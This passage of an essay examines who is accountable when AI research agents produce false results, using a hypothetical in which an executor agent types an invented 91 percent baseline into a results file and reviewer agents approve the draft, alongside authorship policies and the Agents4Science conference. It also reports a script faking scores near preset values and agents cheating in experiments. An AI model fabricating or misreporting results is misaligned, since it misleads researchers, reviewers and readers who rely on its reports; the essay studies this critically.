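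This example shows how a person can notice a doubtful result without reading any code. The society rewards agents for replicating or refuting earlier work, and those agents never communicate with the ones they check. Agents also can't easily evade control over the credit pool, because their project can't continue without credit, whatever they have concluded.

But the mayor understands much less of each project than someone who approves handoffs. An error in a funded project can last until the final report, and the mayor must rely on that report or another group's replication to find it. The replicating agents may share the original group's blind spots because, as Asaria and colleagues acknowledge, language-model agents start out alike.

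The pipeline can also create new reviewing work. One small call drew almost a hundred proposals, because an agent can write one with very little effort. AI judges score them all, so someone has to check the judges. The judge of boldness scored the same proposals about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the other two judges did. The proposals may have been timid or the judge too harsh, and Asaria and colleagues suggest scoring them again with changed instructions to find out.

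The society has not yet been compared with a central planner or an unorganised group on the same budget, and outside reviewers have not assessed its papers. Budgets limit how much a mistake can waste, which matters most when experiments are expensive. Ana's weak baseline cost almost nothing to run, so a spending limit would not have stopped it.

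## Who answers for the results

Suppose Ana turns her project into a paper. This time the executor never runs the old filter and instead types 91 percent into the results file. The planner checks that the file has an entry for each filter, the reviewer sees a consistent draft and approves it, and the reporter writes the manuscript. Ana reads the abstract, signs as the only author and submits the paper before the conference's midnight deadline. The conference publishes it. Months later, another researcher doubts the figure and writes to ask for the log of a run that never took place.

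Someone now has to explain how the number got into the paper, correct it and bear the consequences. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) calls people responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, and accountable if they have to answer for it or face sanctions. All four of Ana's agents contributed to the false paper, but it is much less clear that any of them can be accountable for it.

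### Can a reviewer agent be accountable?

Ana could ask the reviewer agent why it approved the draft, but agents' explanations don't reliably show why they made a decision. The agent could still search the logs and report that no script loaded the old filter, which Ana could then confirm herself.

Agents come closer to being able to correct the record. In the experiment with 936 agents, one withdrew its own submission after finding leaked answers. Ana's executor could finally run the old filter and draft a correction, but only if someone starts it. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), says a paper's corresponding author should remain available after publication to answer critiques and requests for data. Those requests may come years later, after Ana has deleted the pipeline and the company has withdrawn the model.

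Sanctions are the hardest part of accountability. Ana can switch the reviewer off or rewrite its instructions, which may well improve the pipeline, but the agent loses no money, career or reputation. In Vaid's experiments, a note about a penalised teammate reduced cheating because it was in the agents' context, so the penalty would not deter an agent that starts without the note.

An agent labelled "auditor" can therefore do much of the accounting for a result, but nobody can hold it responsible for doing so. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) excludes AI tools as authors partly because they are not legal entities, and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. A more capable model would not change this, but a new law might, since companies can already sign contracts. But Thompson points out that when people hold an organisation responsible, individual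 members still bear many of the consequences and individual officials still have to respond. An agent with legal status would presumably also need people to bear consequences and respond.

### What the authorship rules require

ICMJE recommends that every author meet four criteria:

1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the paper or review it critically;
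3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy.

Ana's agents did the first two kinds of work and could produce an approval on request, but the last criterion excludes them. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should not list or cite an AI tool as an author.

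Ana may not meet the same criteria. She supplied the question and the messages, but reading an abstract hardly counts as a critical review of the manuscript. Banning AI authors doesn't ensure that a person has done an author's work, and if Ana fails the review criterion, her paper has no qualified author.

Computer science conferences have had to consider papers like hers more directly. ICLR's 2026 policies cover the extreme case where a language model produces an entire piece of research, and still require a human author "for accountability". ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires a disclosure section, organised by task. Authors must disclose whether they used AI to propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results. ICLR only recommends disclosure for drafting the text. If a language model produces a substantial falsehood, ICLR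 treats it as the authors' breach of the code of ethics and may reject the paper without review.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) no longer asks authors to disclose AI help with writing, but they must still describe how they used AI in the research. The computing education conference SIGCSE TS, in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, quotes the ACM rule that all named authors are accountable for problematic content, whatever its source. ACM can retract a paper if such problems are discovered after publication.

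Disclosing that agents planned the study, wrote the code and interpreted the results would not have helped Ana's readers much, because they still would not have known whether anyone had looked for the run. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that a list of the stages that involved AI is less informative once AI takes part in all of them. Readers need to know where human judgment remained and how the model's output shaped particular claims.

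The penalties for breaking these rules fall on people. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, according to CERN Courier (2026). It typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they consented to the paper, but it would leave a collaboration of thousands to identify the member at fault.

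The penalty requires incontrovertible evidence, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. 404 Media reports another example, a leftover comment with instructions to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments". Ana would probably escape the penalty, because an invented 91 percent looks like any other number. A pipeline that deletes such comments would protect its users from suspension without making any result more reliable.

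Human reviewers can face penalties too. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that in 2026 the machine learning conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken rules on AI use that they had agreed to. ICLR holds reviewers responsible for falsehoods in reviews that a model wrote for them. Conferences can therefore hold someone other than the author responsible for each review, whereas Ana has to answer for both the draft and her AI reviewer's approval of it.

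### A conference with AI first authors

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required an AI system as first author and allowed people as co-authors. *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025) criticises existing norms for encouraging researchers to hide or play down AI's contributions. To make these contributions visible, the organisers published the papers and reviews along with checklists of what people and AI had done.

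In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed each one, human experts also assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the committee accepted 48.

An automated check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 142 of the 253 papers. The program searched the web for each reference and flagged any without a match, so some flags may be mistakes. Even so, naming a human author did not ensure that someone had looked up the references.

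The AI reviewers were also unreliable as a group. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had shown only the positive results. An author who wanted to blame a reviewer for passing a bad paper could easily have found a favourable review.

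Papers whose authors rated AI's share of the work at 95 percent or more in every stage made up 23.3 percent of submissions but only 14.9 percent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more people. The evidence is thin, because about seven such papers were accepted when their share of submissions would predict eleven, and the authors rated AI's share themselves. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage were almost as common among accepted papers (55.3 percent) as among all submissions (56.7 percent).

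People took a larger part in forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and left more of the data analysis and writing to AI. This matters for accountability because someone has to compare the claims with the results during those later stages. Min Min Fong, an economist whose team studied car towing in San Francisco, described one such check in the Science News article *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*. The AI kept citing the wrong date for the start of a fee waiver, and Fong found the error only by going to the original source.

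Agents4Science and ICMJE therefore disagree about credit more than about accountability. The Agents4Science organisers gave models first place on the byline but also concluded that human co-authors had to check the references carefully. A journal could record an agent's contribution in detail without making it an author, much as some journals already publish what each person contributed.

### Three ways for responsibility to go astray

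It may be unclear whether Ana should answer for her paper. Responsibility can be spread among so many people that none seems to deserve much blame, perhaps nobody deserves blame, or the blame may fall on the wrong person.

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the *problem of many hands*: when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Ana was the only person who handled the paper before submission, but others made the failure possible. Someone wrote the agents' instructions without telling any of them to look for the run, a company trained a model that invents results, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Each of them can blame the others. Dividing the work among four agents makes it harder to follow what happened, but it doesn't add anyone to blame.

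Thompson replies by describing the failure more specifically. It may be impossible to say who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but possible to say who skipped a safety precaution. Likewise, a false paper has many causes, but Ana submitted it without looking for the run. Ignorance is a poor excuse when a fault is common enough that a competent person would expect it, and research agents invent results that often. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also think it too hasty to conclude that individual responsibility is missing in principle.

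Individual wrongdoing may still not account for all of the harm. Thompson proposes naming overseers who must monitor how an organisation works and either change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to blame next time. Ana's university could name someone who must revise the agents' instructions after a failure, since otherwise the next paper will go through the same pipeline with the same check missing.

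People usually hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither can be morally responsible for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*. In Ana's case, neither she nor the developer could have predicted that the executor would invent this number on this run.

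The main reply is that Ana didn't need to predict it, only to know that agents sometimes invent results and to check before publishing. The executor made up the number, but Ana published it, and she had full control over that decision. This reply is weaker when a reasonable check would have found nothing, as with the Kimi Code script that generated random numbers close to preset scores. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) argues that only people who can actually check can bear responsibility.

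It also helps to ask which kind of responsibility is missing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robot swarms, lists four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* means that nobody can fairly be blamed. Ana can be, if opening the folder would have exposed the problem.
- A *moral accountability gap* means that nobody can explain the reason for a decision. This gap exists here, because the logs show that the executor typed the number but not why.
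- A *public accountability gap* means that citizens get no explanation from a public institution. It would arise if the university bought the filter and refused to explain its choice.
- An *active responsibility gap* means that nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. This describes the evening of the deadline quite well.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, writes in its summary that this protection comes "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Ana fits this description in some ways. The polished manuscript she received from the pipeline contained no sign of the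 missing run, and a suspension would punish her while leaving the pipeline and its developer unaffected.

However, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that the person nearest to a system may also have a duty to prevent harm. It recommends asking whether the person could have acted differently in practice and understood the situation well enough. Ana had more choice than an operator with a few seconds to take over from a machine, because she could have opened the folder or missed the deadline. If her department had ordered her to sign 100 papers in ten days, about the rate at which FARS produced them, she would have a much better defence, and most of the blame should go to whoever gave the order.

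### Dividing the duties among people

Even if all authors are accountable for everything, they still have to decide who checks what. A team could name one guarantor for the whole paper, name a person for each stage, or share liability with the system's developer.

| | One guarantor | A person for each stage | Shared with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Time and knowledge to test every main claim | An expert check of one stage and what it received | The user checks results; the developer documents limits and fixes faults |
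| Records it relies on | Links from claims to runs; the reviewer's objections | Each role's log and context; the files at each handoff | Versions of the model, instructions and code; the user's settings |
| Main weakness | The guarantor may sign without looking | A check may fall between two people | Each side may blame the other |

With a guarantor, the researcher who doubts the 91 percent knows whom to ask. A formal argument also supports having one person in charge. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about group decisions in which members judge several criteria separately, as a hiring committee might. If the procedure ensures that someone is responsible for every outcome, and never makes different people responsible for different features of it, the theorem implies that a single member determines the decision.

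The theorem doesn't apply directly to a research pipeline, which is not a committee of this kind, but it does suggest that a guarantor needs control as well as a title. Ana's signature means little if she cannot stop the paper or see the files behind it. One guarantor with enough time should be sufficient for a project with two filters and a few minutes of computing. Few people could vouch alone for a project that combines, say, genetics, statistics and a large body of code.

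A larger project may need a named person responsible for each stage. ICMJE already expects authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. A statistician responsible for Ana's experiment would have had only one short log to read and could have noticed that the old filter never ran. But dividing responsibility this way can create the same gaps between supervisors that exist between the agents' roles.

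*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) assigns responsibility by claim instead of by stage. For each claim *g*, it defines R(*g*) as the set of identifiable researchers who take responsibility for presenting the claim as warranted. Ana's team would need at least one name beside "the old filter scores 91 percent" and at least one beside "the new filter is the better choice". The team should remove any claim that nobody will put their name to. The person responsible for the second claim would also have a reason to question the baseline, which a person in charge of one stage might not. This works best with records that link claims to runs and a guarantor who confirms that the named people have done their checks. Otherwise, they may sign for claims as quickly as Ana signed the paper.

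*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that, at least initially, the person, group or company that created an AI scientist will be responsible for its results and get the credit for them. This would encourage developers to prevent invented results but give users less reason to look for them. Researchers who supplied the question and the data might also object to losing the credit.

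*Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), on research into the universe and matter, divides responsibility more narrowly for software in general, with users answering for scientific results and developers for complete and accessible documentation. Under this rule, Ana would still have to correct her paper. If the developer knew that the executor sometimes filled in missing results but didn't document it, the developer should answer for the omission. If the documentation included an instruction to compare every result with its log, most of the fault would be Ana's.

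Settling such a dispute would require the records, and the developer may be the only one who has them. One company may also have trained the model while another wrote the agents' instructions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that chains of delegated research tasks may pass between institutions, so there may be no single organisation that holds the whole log. Users should therefore keep their own copy of the logs, along with the versions of the model and instructions they used. Ana would need that copy even to ask the developer for an explanation, because the authorship rules above place duties on authors, and the developer is not an author of the paper.
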